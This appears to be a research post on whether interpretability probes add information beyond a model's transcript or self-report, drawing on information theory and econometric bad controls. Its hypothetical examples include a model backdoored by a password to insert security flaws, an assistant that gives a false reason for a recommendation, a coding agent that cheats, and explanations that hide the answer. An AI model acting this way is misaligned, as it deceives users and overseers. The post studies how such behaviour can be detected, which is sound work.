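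The assumption that different texts produce different activations looks safe. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) acknowledges that individual components of a model can give the same result for different inputs, but concludes that the model as a whole does not. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof of this by Nikolaou and colleagues, which holds under certain conditions that GPT-2 meets.

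The same argument applies to models that write text one token at a time. At each position, the activations depend only on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the text up to that point. Write θ for the weights, X for the text so far and A for all the activations up to the same point. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* derives

I(S;A|θ) = I(S;X|θ)

Someone who knows the weights and has the full transcript therefore gains 0 bits from the activations, or from any probe or description based on them. Random sampling does not change this, because the transcript includes the tokens already picked, and tokens not yet picked have not affected the activations.

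Some questions can be answered from the transcript alone, without the weights. The same paper considers facts that the text settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. A description of an activation cannot contain more information about such a fact than the activation does, and the activation cannot contain more than the transcript.

Someone who has only a model's self-report can learn a great deal from a tool that just recovers parts of the prompt. The model's activations depend on the whole preceding text, including instructions and documents that the report may not mention.

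The theorem is correct, but it assumes abilities that no reader of the transcript has. To extract everything from the text, the reader would have to run the model mentally, token by token, and understand the result. The question becomes more realistic if we either limit what the reader can compute or drop the assumption that the reader knows the weights.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. The messages contain a lot of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but an officer who can't break it learns almost nothing from them. Decrypting the messages makes the existing information usable without adding any Shannon information.

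Xu and colleagues capture this by restricting the reader to a family V of prediction methods. V might contain every linear classifier, for instance, or every neural network of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains is then the average surprisal of the best method in the family, and the V-information from X to S is the reduction that X brings about:

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|X)

If the family V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can increase usable information. A limited reader can therefore learn more from a model's activations than from the text the model computed them from. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may hold a lot of information about a property in a form so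 tangled that a linear reader can use little of it.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that a monitor may do better with a model's reasoning than with its final output, even if the reasoning contains less Shannon information, because the reasoning can state cues that are only implicit in the output.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) extended V-information to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. Researchers had usually trained one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtracted the scores. Subtracting penalises the activations for lacking information the baseline already has. In the exam example, the report provides 0.531 bits on its own and the activation tool provides 0.278, so subtraction gives the tool a score of −0.253 even though it adds 0.10 bits to what the report provides.

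Conditional probing instead gives the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B and the activations A, the other receives B with zeros in place of the activations, and the difference between their scores estimates

I_V(A → S|B) = H_V(S|B) − H_V(S|B,A)

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on ELMo, a language model that has an input layer with one fixed entry per word and two further layers that use context. They measured how much information about parts of speech each of those two layers held beyond what was in the input layer. The amount fell from 0.20 bits in the lower layer to 0.16 in the upper one when measured by subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured by conditional probing. Part of the apparent loss was therefore information that the input layer already contained.

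The weakness of V-information is that someone has to choose V, and choosing a poor reader of the text makes any tool look good. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a clear example from Othello, a board game in which discs change colour when the opponent traps them. Researchers had trained a language model on lists of moves and found that probes on its activations could predict the board. The moves determine the board, so a reader that plays them through can reconstruct it without a probe. Garg compared the probes with a more limited reader, which tracks who placed each disc but doesn't work out the colour changes.

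A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, compared with 80% for the limited reader, so its score is not evidence of anything beyond the placement of the discs. Another linear probe predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. It was right 99% of the time, compared with 81% for the limited reader. This probe adds a lot of information, but only for someone who can't work out the colour changes.

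Garg also warns that a gain can shrink because there is less left to find. In one experiment, small neural networks learned to combine the numerical results of several studies into one overall estimate. When the test data became noisier, the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31, measured as a share of the target's variance. But the most that could be added to the baseline, which Garg calls the headroom, had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33. The probe captured about 95% of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain is not evidence that the networks' representations got worse.

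Hewitt and colleagues deliberately do not say which family V is correct. Pimentel and colleagues had argued for always using the best available probe, because a weaker one underestimates the information in the activations. That makes sense for estimating Shannon information. For a comparison with the transcript, the reader of the text needs to be as strong as the probe, or the gain will partly measure the reader's weakness.

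In practice, a probe also has to learn from limited data, and it can do worse when given more information. Pimentel and colleagues compared how well BERT's activations and fixed word representations that ignore context predict parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory BERT could not do worse, but its estimated gain was slightly negative in six languages, which the researchers attributed to limited training data.

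Pimentel and Cotterell later built this possibility into the definition by measuring information for a reader who may hold mistaken beliefs. Suppose two fair coins are unrelated, but the reader thinks they match two times in three. Someone who ignores the second coin has an average surprisal of 1 bit about the first. The mistaken reader's average is 1.085 bits, so seeing the second coin adds 0.085 bits of surprisal. An interpretability tool can harm people who trust it too much in the same way.

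A newer measure, epiplexity, also assumes limited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that it measures how much structure a reader can extract from data, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. It is therefore not a direct substitute for measuring what a tool reveals about one particular state.

### When the weights are uncertain

A reader who does not know a model's weights can learn from its activations, even with unlimited computing power. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that activations depend on the weights as well as the text, so they may reveal a disposition from training that the transcript does not show.

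Suppose a developer has an ordinary model and a copy with a planted goal of inserting security flaws into code whenever a prompt contains a certain password. The developer tosses a coin to choose which model to run, then gives an auditor the transcript. If the password never comes up and the two models otherwise write the same things, the transcript provides 0 bits about which model it was, however skilled the auditor is. If training also left a trace in the activations, and a probe identifies either model correctly 80% of the time, the probe adds 0.278 bits.

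If the developer also hands over the weights, the auditor has all the information needed to determine what the model would do with any prompt, including one with the password. The activations then add no information in Shannon's sense. In practice, nobody can read a goal off billions of numbers, so the auditor is again limited by computation. Developers are usually in this situation, because they have their own models' weights.

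The example also shows that the state a tool is meant to detect has to vary. A planted goal is either present in a model or absent, so conversations from a single model can't show how well a tool detects it. Researchers need several models, some with the goal and some without. They should also give the models without the goal a similar amount of extra training, because otherwise a probe may pick up signs of the training instead of the goal.

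### Privileged information and the choice of observer

Whether a tool reveals something new depends on what its user could already learn without it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information about a model privileged if one can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. They trace the idea to the philosopher William Alston.

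*Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston, 1971) examines the view that people know their own thoughts and feelings better than anyone else can. Philosophers have disagreed about what makes this knowledge better. Some held that people cannot be wrong about their own mental states, and others that nobody could have grounds to doubt people's beliefs about those states. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* notes that Alston lists well over a dozen senses of "privileged access". Alston did not count mere confidence as an advantage, since small children are often unable to imagine that their parents are mistaken.

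For Alston, the privileged party is the person whose mind is in question. For Li and colleagues, it is whoever inspects the model, and the model's account of itself may have no special standing. Researchers who study whether models can introspect stay closer to Alston and ask whether the model itself has an advantage. Both uses compare the privileged party with another observer, so it matters what information that observer has.

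Suppose a developer instructs a shopping assistant to promote Acme printers, and a user asks for a good printer. The model's visible reasoning includes the fact that Acme's printer costs more than a rival's. The model then recommends Acme's and, when the user asks why, answers that it is the most reliable. The table lists four true findings that a tool might recover from the activations and shows which observers would learn something new from each.

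| Finding | Has the self-report | Has the whole output | Has the whole transcript | Can also query the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model registered that Acme's printer costs more | New | Known | Known | Known |
| The developer told the model to promote Acme | New | New | Known | Known |
| Without that instruction, the model would have recommended the rival | New | New | New | Can find out by removing the instruction |
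| Training planted a preference that only a secret password activates | New | New | New | New, unless they guess the password |

A tool that recovers the price comparison or the developer's instruction is useful and deserves credit for going beyond the self-report. But both findings are in the transcript, so they are not privileged in any strong sense. The effect of the instruction is not written down anywhere, so finding it goes beyond the transcript, but it is still not privileged by Li and colleagues' stricter standard, because anyone who can prompt the model can rerun the conversation without the instruction. Only the planted preference meets that standard, and only if nobody is likely to find the password.

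An observer who has more text can gain more from a tool. If a tool finds that "the model preferred the second printer on the list", an observer with the whole transcript can look up which printer that was, but one with only the self-report cannot. Identifying the printer requires both the tool's finding and the transcript, so the observer with the transcript learns more from the tool.

The observer's abilities matter too. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires a model to report on its own state better than another model can from the same prompt and generated text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes another approach that counts needing less computation as privileged access. By analogy, a probe could be worth having even if a language model could work out the same answer from the transcript, provided the probe used much less computation. That would be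 a good reason to use the probe as a monitor, but it would not show that the probe had found anything a careful reader of the transcript would miss.

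## Bad controls in econometrics and what carries over

A researcher who wants to measure what an interpretability tool adds to a model's self-report has to include the report in the analysis. Economists call such a variable a control, and they know that some controls bias estimates of cause and effect, usually because the supposed cause has influenced the control. A self-report often has this problem, because the state the researcher wants to study may also have influenced what the model reported.

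Economists often estimate effects by regression, which fits an equation that predicts an outcome from several variables. Each variable's coefficient is the predicted change in the outcome when that variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, collected the prices and sales ranks of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon and found almost no relationship between the two, although a higher price ought to put buyers off. One likely reason is that a well-known brand makes a car both more popular and more expensive. Controlling for brand, by comparing cars of the same brand, would remove that part of the problem. Brand is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and regressions often need to control for such variables.

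### The timing rule

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, quote a typical definition from a textbook by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. Under this definition, a control is bad if it could itself be an outcome of the experiment the analyst has in mind. Good controls are variables whose values were already fixed when the cause of interest was determined.

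*Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) recounts Angrist and Pischke's example of the effect of college on earnings. Suppose a lottery sends 100 of 200 people to college. Office jobs pay £40,000 and manual jobs pay £25,000, whether or not the worker has a degree. If 70 of the graduates and 20 of the others get office jobs, the graduates earn £35,500 on average and the others £28,000, so college raises earnings by £7,500. An analyst who controls for occupation compares only people in the same kind of job and finds no difference, because college raised earnings only by helping people get office jobs.

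### Chains, forks and colliders

Cinelli and colleagues object that Angrist and Pischke's rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for telling good controls from bad. They prefer to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then trace every route between the supposed cause and the outcome. The routes consist of chains, forks and colliders.

In a chain, a cause affects an intermediate variable, which affects an outcome, as college affects occupation and occupation affects earnings. Controlling for the intermediate variable blocks the chain and the effect that passes through it. In a fork, one variable affects two others, as brand affects both price and sales. Controlling for brand blocks the fork, which helps because brand would otherwise make price and sales look related even if price had no effect on sales.

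A collider is a variable that two others both affect. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately crude model of Hollywood:

fame = talent + friendliness + luck

If fame is the sum of talent, friendliness and luck, and these three are unrelated and vary equally, then among equally famous people the unfriendly ones are probably more talented, since something other than friendliness must have made them famous. A regression that predicts talent from friendliness and fame gives friendliness a coefficient of −0.5, although friendliness has no effect on talent. Fame is a collider, a variable that both talent and friendliness affect, and controlling for it creates an association between them.

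One more rule matters a great deal for self-reports. Controlling for an effect of some variable amounts to partly controlling for the variable itself.

The timing rule can fail because a variable that was fixed beforehand may be a collider. Cinelli and colleagues consider whether one person's civic engagement spreads to a friend. The friendship came first, but it may depend on how altruistic each person is, and altruism also affects how engaged each becomes. Looking only at pairs of friends can then make engagement seem contagious even if neither friend has influenced the other. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite an argument that this collider bias is usually smaller than the bias from omitting a confounder, and Pearl's reply that it depends on the case.

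Controlling for a variable that the cause affects may also be harmless. Suppose a training course raises pay and also leads some people to join a mailing list. If joining has no effect on pay and nothing besides the course connects the two, controlling for membership does not bias the estimated effect of the course, though it may make the estimate less precise.

The mailing list could even be a useful control. Suppose the analyst has data only on people who answered a survey, and list members and highly motivated people were both more likely to answer. Motivated people also earn more. Among those who answered, taking the course is related to motivation through list membership, and controlling for membership removes that connection.

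### How a bad control distorts an effect

Economists call the mistake in the college example overcontrol. A control can cause this mistake even if it isn't on the causal route. For example, an analyst who doesn't know people's occupations might control for whether they own a suit. Owning a suit doesn't raise anyone's pay in this example, but office workers are more likely to own one, so comparing people who own suits partly means comparing people with the same kind of job.

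Cinelli and colleagues derive the size of the error for variables that all have a variance of 1 and are linked by straight-line relationships. Write a for the effect of college on occupation, b for the effect of occupation on earnings and c for the effect of occupation on owning a suit. The true effect of college is ab, but the regression gives

ab × (1 − c²) ÷ (1 − a²c²)

If a is 0.5 and c is 0.9, the estimate is 24% of the true effect. If suits were unrelated to occupation, c would be 0 and the estimate would be right.

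The control can also be a consequence of the outcome, which leads to what Cinelli and colleagues call case-control bias. They suggest it as one explanation for why men's average height in Britain and the United States apparently fell in the nineteenth century while childhood nutrition improved. Some of the data came from soldiers, and tall men may have enlisted less often because they had better opportunities in civilian life. If so, studying only soldiers selects people by an effect of their height.

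The formula for this bias is the same with b set to 1, where a is now the effect of the cause on the outcome and c is the effect of the outcome on the control. If the cause affects the control only through the outcome, the estimate is zero when the true effect is zero. A nonzero estimate is therefore still evidence of an effect, although the size of the estimate will be wrong. But an estimate of zero can also occur when there is an effect. For example, everyone who received the same letter from the bank got the same decision, so an analyst who controls for the letter will find no effect of income on approval, even if income is all the bank considers.

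The bad controls so far have hidden or shrunk an effect, but they can also reverse it. In the United States in 1991, infants born to smokers were more likely to die than infants born to non-smokers. Among infants with a low birth weight, however, those born to smokers were less likely to die. Taken at face value, this finding, known as the birth-weight paradox, suggests that smoking protects small babies.

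Cinelli and colleagues offer the more plausible explanation that birth weight is a collider. Smoking lowers it, but so do birth defects and malnutrition, which may be much more dangerous than smoking. The invented figures below show how this could work, assuming birth defects are equally common in both groups.

| | Smokers' infants | Deaths | Non-smokers' infants | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight from birth defects | 200 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
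| Low weight from smoking | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal weight | 8,800 | 44 | 9,800 | 49 |
| All | 10,000 | 114 | 10,000 | 89 |

Smoking causes 25 extra deaths, yet among infants with low birth weight, 5.8% of the smokers' infants die, compared with 20% of the non-smokers' infants. All the non-smokers' infants in that comparison have birth defects, while most of the smokers' infants do not.

Chernozhukov and colleagues show the same reversal in a linear model. Smoking raises mortality by 2 units in total, 1 directly and 1 by lowering birth weight. Controlling for birth weight changes the estimate to 1 − κ/2, where κ is the direct effect of the other dangers on mortality. When κ is greater than 2, the estimate is negative, so smoking appears to reduce mortality.

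### When dropping the variable also fails

Economists usually respond to a bad control by leaving it out. Caetano and colleagues show that this can also give a wrong answer. They study difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changes in two groups. To find out how losing a job affects earnings, for example, an economist compares the change in earnings among workers who lost their jobs with the change among workers who kept theirs. The method assumes that earnings in the two groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had lost their job. That assumption is more believable for workers in the same occupation, but losing a job can push people into a different occupation.

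Suppose office workers' pay would have risen by £4,000 over the period and factory workers' pay would have stayed the same. Half of the workers who lose their jobs come from offices and half from factories, and all of them end up in factory jobs, earning £2,000 less than before. The true effect is a loss of £6,000 for the former office workers and £2,000 for the factory workers, or £4,000 on average. Among the workers who keep their jobs, 80% are in offices.

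| Workers compared | Change after losing a job | Change in comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers, ignoring occupation | −£2,000 | +£3,200 | −£5,200 |
| Workers in the same occupation now | −£2,000 | £0 | −£2,000 |
| Workers in the same occupation before | −£2,000 | +£2,000 | −£4,000 |

Ignoring occupation exaggerates the loss, because the comparison group contains too many office workers. Using the current occupation understates it, because former office workers should be compared with people still in offices. The economist needs the occupation each worker would have had without losing the job, which nobody observes.

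Caetano and colleagues propose two ways to avoid this problem. One is to control for the earlier occupation, as in the last row. This works if workers who started in the same occupation would have had similar occupations later, or if only the earlier occupation matters for the trend. The other is to use more information, such as earlier earnings, to estimate which occupations the displaced workers would have held, and to control for those. Both need data on the same people over time, and Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that in some studies none of these assumptions will be plausible.

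Caetano and colleagues tested their methods on a survey that followed 3,231 Americans from 1992 to 2002, of whom 748 lost a job through a layoff or closure. Their main estimate was that losing a job lowered earnings by about 7%. Traditional regressions gave a loss of almost 10%, whether or not they included occupation. Most of that gap probably comes from the older regression method, since methods closer to their own gave estimates only 3–4% smaller than theirs, again with or without occupation. Economists often run an analysis both with and without a bad control to check that it makes little difference, but Caetano and colleagues point out that the two results can agree and still both be wrong.

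### An honest report can hide a cause

The same errors can arise when researchers study what influences a language model. Suppose they want to know whether a hint changes its answers to multiple-choice questions. For each question, they toss a coin and add "I think the answer is C" if it lands heads. The hint makes the model lean towards C internally. The strength of that leaning determines how strongly the model favours C in its answer, and also affects its reply when the researchers ask how inclined it was to choose C.

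Write D for the planted hint (1 if present, 0 if absent), S for the internal leaning, B for the behaviour and R for the report:

S = D + u

B = S

R = S + v

Here u is everything else that affects the leaning, and v is the error in the report. Both have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the hint. The variance of u is 1 and the variance of v is 0.25, so the report is fairly accurate.

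The hint raises B by 1. Because a coin toss decided which questions got the hint, simply comparing the two groups gives the right answer. If the researchers add the report to the regression, they get

B = 0.2 × D + 0.8 × R

and the estimated effect of the hint falls from 1 to 0.2.

Two conversations in which the model reports a leaning of 1 show why. In the one with the hint, the hint is enough to account for the report, so the best estimate of S is 1. In the one without it, u and v must add up to 1. Since u contributes four-fifths of their combined variance, the best estimates are 0.8 for u and 0.2 for v, which puts S at 0.8. The regression has therefore matched a conversation that had the hint with one in which something else pushed the model almost as far towards C.

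This is overcontrol, with the report in the role of the suit. The report has no influence on the answer, but it is an effect of the leaning through which the hint works. In this example, the coefficient on the hint is

var(v) ÷ (var(u) + var(v))

so it depends on how accurate the report is.

| Variance of the report's error | Estimated effect of the hint |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
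| 0.01 | 0.01 |

The true effect is 1 in every row. The more honest the report, the more a real cause inside the model seems to vanish.

A probe that reads the leaning can look useless for the same reason. Suppose the researchers use only conversations without the hint, so that S has a variance of 1, and the probe's reading is S plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25. In a regression that predicts B from the probe alone, the probe's coefficient is 0.8. It falls to 0.44 when the researchers add a report that is as accurate as the probe, and to 0.04 when they add one with an error variance of 0.01, although the probe is equally good each time. If the model later began to give unreliable reports, with an error variance of 4, the coefficient would rise to 0.76.

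If the probe measured the leaning without error, its coefficient would stay at 1 when any imperfect report was added to the regression. The regression would then include the leaning itself, so the report would be as harmless a control as the mailing list.

Models also generate reports on what they have already done, with their earlier answer in context. Such a report can be a consequence of the behaviour, just as the letter is a consequence of the bank's decision. Controlling for the report, or keeping only the conversations in which the model acknowledges the behaviour in its output, can then cause case-control bias.

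In the hint experiment, leaving the report out solves the problem because the researchers assigned the hint at random. It may not be enough in ordinary conversations, where users decide when to suggest an answer and might do so mainly when the model would have given that answer anyway. Ignoring the model's prior leaning would then exaggerate the effect of the suggestion, while controlling for a report made after the suggestion would remove part of the real effect. Researchers could instead control for a report made before the suggestion, as economists can control for a worker's earlier occupation. Researchers can also rerun the conversation without the suggestion to see what the model would have reported, which economists cannot do with workers.

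### A report can create a connection

Controlling for a report can also cause the opposite error by making a tool look informative about a state it does not read. Suppose a model recognises half of its tasks as tests, and half of the prompts contain a formatting mistake. The two are independent. Afterwards the researchers ask, "Did anything about this task seem odd?" The model always notices the formatting mistakes, and it answers "yes" if it noticed one, recognised a test, or both.

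Write S for recognising a test, P for the formatting mistake and R for the report. In 1,000 conversations, the expected answers are:

| | Formatting mistake | No formatting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test | 250 "yes" | 250 "yes" |
| Did not recognise a test | 250 "yes" | 250 "no" |

A probe that detects only formatting mistakes carries no information about S on its own, because the model recognises a test in half of the conversations with a mistake and in half of those without one. But the probe does carry information about S among the 750 conversations in which the model answers "yes". In that group, the model recognised a test in every conversation without a mistake and in half of those with a mistake.

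With the report alone, the average uncertainty about S is 0.69 bits. A "no" leaves no uncertainty, while a "yes" leaves a two-thirds chance that the model recognised a test. Adding the probe limits the uncertainty to the 500 conversations with a formatting mistake, each with 1 bit, so the average falls to 0.50 bits. The conditional mutual information, which measures what the probe adds to the report, is therefore about 0.19 bits.

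Someone who has only the report can predict S better with the probe's help. But this doesn't show that the probe detects whether the model recognised a test, because a text search for formatting mistakes would improve the prediction just as much. The direction of the relationship is also a warning sign. Among the "yes" answers, the model is less likely to have recognised a test when the probe reads positive.

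Controlling for a collider can also reverse the apparent effect of a cue, as it does with smoking. Suppose researchers give a coding agent a tight deadline on some tasks to see whether this makes it cheat. A deadline and a harder task each make the agent more likely to report that it struggled, and a harder task also makes it more likely to cheat. Among tasks where the agent reports struggling, those without a deadline tend to be harder, so the agent may cheat more on them.

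Cinelli and colleagues' formula for this pattern, again with every variance equal to 1, can give a sense of scale. If the deadline raises cheating by 0.2 and the other three effects are each 0.6, the estimate after controlling for the report is

0.2 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = −0.14

The deadline now appears to make the agent more honest.

### Causal estimates and predictive scores

A bad control biases an estimate of what would happen if someone changed the cause, while leakage inflates a predictive score with information the predictor should not have. The two are easy to confuse because the same variable, such as the bank's letter, can cause both. But leakage can also occur without controls, as when someone tests a model on cases from its own training data.

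A variable can also improve prediction legitimately and still be a bad control. In the hint experiment, adding the report to the regression reduces the unexplained variance in B from 1 to 0.2. The predictions get much better, but the estimate of the hint's effect gets much worse. The researchers would be right to use the report if they only wanted to predict the model's answer and the report was available in time.

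Chernozhukov and colleagues make a similar point about Hollywood. Among people with above-average fame, their model's best straight-line prediction of talent is roughly 0.6 − friendliness ÷ 4. For an extremely unfriendly star, with a friendliness of −20, the predicted talent is about 5.6, compared with a population average of zero. That prediction is sensible in the model, even though becoming less friendly would not increase anyone's talent.

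Even for causal questions, whether a control is bad depends on which effect the researcher wants. For example, economists disagree about whether studies of gender pay discrimination should control for education and occupation, which discrimination may also have affected. In a simple model from Chernozhukov and colleagues, controlling for them isolates discrimination in how employers set wages. Leaving them out gives a broader figure that also includes discrimination in access to education and occupations, as well as any differences in men's and women's preferences. The model assumes, among other things, that men and women with the same education and occupation are equally productive.

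The model's self-report belongs in the analysis as a control when the question is what another measurement adds to it. A developer who already collects self-reports and is deciding whether to run a probe needs to know how much the probe adds, even if accurate reports make that gain small. A small gain would be poor evidence that the probe fails to read the model's internal state, or that the state has no effect on behaviour.

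Economists ask a comparable question when they estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the effect a cause would have if someone held an intermediate variable fixed. In the college example, this effect is zero because a degree doesn't raise pay within either kind of job. Controlling for occupation is the right way to estimate it, unless something unmeasured, such as ambition, affects both occupation and pay. In that case, occupation is also a collider, and the estimate will be biased. The linear model of birth weight has this problem, since the direct effect of smoking is 1 but controlling for birth weight gives 1 − κ/2.

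A model's visible reasoning can be an intermediate variable of this kind if the model writes it before answering. To test whether a hint affects the answer other than through the written reasoning, researchers can insert the same reasoning into conversations with and without the hint. Selecting conversations in which the model happened to write similar reasoning is riskier, because the difficulty of the question may have affected both the reasoning and the answer.

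If the self-report comes after the answer, replacing it with another report would not change the answer, so the controlled direct effect of the hint is still its full effect of 1. The coefficient of 0.2 measures only how much someone who has already read the report should change their prediction of B when they learn that there was a hint.

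## Explanations that give the answer away

The bank's letter states its decision, but an explanation can also reveal a model's answer without stating it. Suppose a program explains each medical diagnosis by showing one fact about the patient: height when pneumonia is likely, and hair colour when a common cold is more likely. Neither fact has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who notices the pattern can work out the diagnosis from which fact appears. This is encoding, because the choice of fact, rather than the fact itself, conveys the answer. The example comes from *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024).

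### A code made of pixels

Many explanation methods show the parts of an input that a prediction supposedly depends on, such as a few words of a review or a few pixels of an image. Some of these methods train two models together. The selector receives the whole input and picks parts of it, and the predictor predicts the label from only those parts. Training rewards correct predictions and limits how much the selector can pick, in the hope that it will learn to pick the parts that matter.

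Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that the selector and predictor can learn a code instead. Suppose the images are handwritten digits, and the selector shows the first pixel of the top row for a 1, the second for a 2 and so on. Those pixels are black in every image, so their values carry no information about the digit. The selector has already classified the image, and the predictor only has to learn which position stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy for some pairs. If the input determines the label, the input has at least as many parts as there are labels, and training penalises every part shown, then the best-scoring pair shows at most one part.

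In an experiment by Puli and colleagues, a method called L2X gave its predictor a single pixel from each image, and the predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. They describe the pixel as part of the black background.

Jethani and colleagues designed a check called EVAL-X to expose such codes. They train a separate evaluator on inputs with about half the parts hidden at random. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the remaining parts carry no information about the label, and the evaluator can learn only from their values. The researchers then give the evaluator the parts the selector picked. The table shows the results for digits and for chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on the digits and 50% on the X-rays.

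| Method | Digits: own predictor | Digits: EVAL-X | X-rays: own predictor | X-rays: EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |

REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, trains the predictor on random selections, so the predictor cannot learn the selector's code. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the parts shown were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X had 3.57. Almost none of this difference had shown up in the results from the methods' own predictors.

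### What the selection reveals

Encoding can occur even when an explanation shows only relevant pixels. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A method that shows only the relevant image presents real evidence but omits the troponin result that determined which image was relevant.

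Puli and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of case. Write y for the label, v for a set of parts, a for their values, and E for whether the method chose to show exactly those parts. The explanation encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur,

P(y | values of v are a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | values of v are a)

Knowing that the method selected these parts helps predict the label, even for someone who already knows the parts' values. This is conditional dependence, the kind of relationship that the gain beyond the self-report also measures. The label can be a fact about the world or another model's output, depending on what the method is meant to explain.

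Their smallest example uses three fair coin tosses, a, b and c, each recorded as 0 or 1. The label y has a 90% chance of equaling a when c is 1, and a 90% chance of equaling b when c is 0. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, so it always shows the coin that y usually matches and never shows c.

Suppose the explanation is "a = 1". Someone who knows how the method works can infer that c is 1, predict that y is 1, and be right 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that a is 1 has to allow for both values of c. If c is 1, the prediction is right 90% of the time, and if c is 0, a is irrelevant and the prediction is right half the time. The accuracy is therefore

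0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%

The other 20 percentage points come from the selection. A user who took the explanation at face value would conclude that a alone predicts y with 90% accuracy, and would be puzzled when the explanation switched from a to b although neither had changed.

### Scores that detect encoding

Two existing scores, ROAR and FRESH, remove the parts that an explanation selects and give a better score when the remaining parts predict the label less well. Puli and colleagues prove that both give their best possible score to the encoding explanation above. When c is 1, for example, removing the explanation's selection takes away a, and neither b nor c helps predict y without it.

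EVAL-X does better, but an encoding explanation can still score at least as high as a non-encoding one. One version of its score is the average log probability of the correct label given only the displayed values, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if its highest-scoring explanation is always non-encoding, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one. EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

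To build a strong detector, STRIPE-X, they subtract a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E; y | displayed values)

The last term is the average information that the selection itself adds about the label, and α scales this penalty. In the coin example, the selection adds 0.147 bits. The table gives the scores in bits for four possible explanations, with α set to 20, the value Puli and colleagues used in their experiments.

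| Explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that matters | No | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Only the coin that matters | Yes | −0.64 | −3.57 |
| Always a | No | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Always c | No | −1.00 | −1.00 |

EVAL-X gives its highest score to the explanation that includes c. But if users want to see only one coin, that explanation is unavailable, and EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation above the other two, whereas STRIPE-X ranks it last. With a large enough penalty, STRIPE-X ranks any encoding explanation below every non-encoding one, because a non-encoding explanation never scores below a blind guess (−1 bit here) and the penalty pushes encoding explanations below that.

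A limit on length can lead REAL-X to produce encoding explanations. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, its choice on every image matched an encoding explanation that shows the relevant animal and hides the colour. Training the predictor on random selections had prevented arbitrary codes, but a single patch could not show both the colour and the relevant animal.

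STRIPE-X relies on a penalty that researchers have to estimate with trained models. If α is large, a small estimation error will give a bad score to an explanation that doesn't encode the answer, but a small α may not penalise some encoding enough. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) raises a broader concern about optimising explanations for such scores, including EVAL-X.

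Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations from Llama 3, a language model. They wrote short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model to judge the sentiment about the film and list the words that mattered, including every word on which it had based its selection.

For the review above, Llama 3 listed "hollow" when the second sentence was "That is it" and "resplendent" when the second sentence said to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78 in natural-logarithm units, far below −0.69, the guaranteed minimum for a non-encoding explanation. The test covered only one model and one artificial kind of review, but in that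 setting, asking for a complete list was not enough to get one.

### Leakage in written explanations

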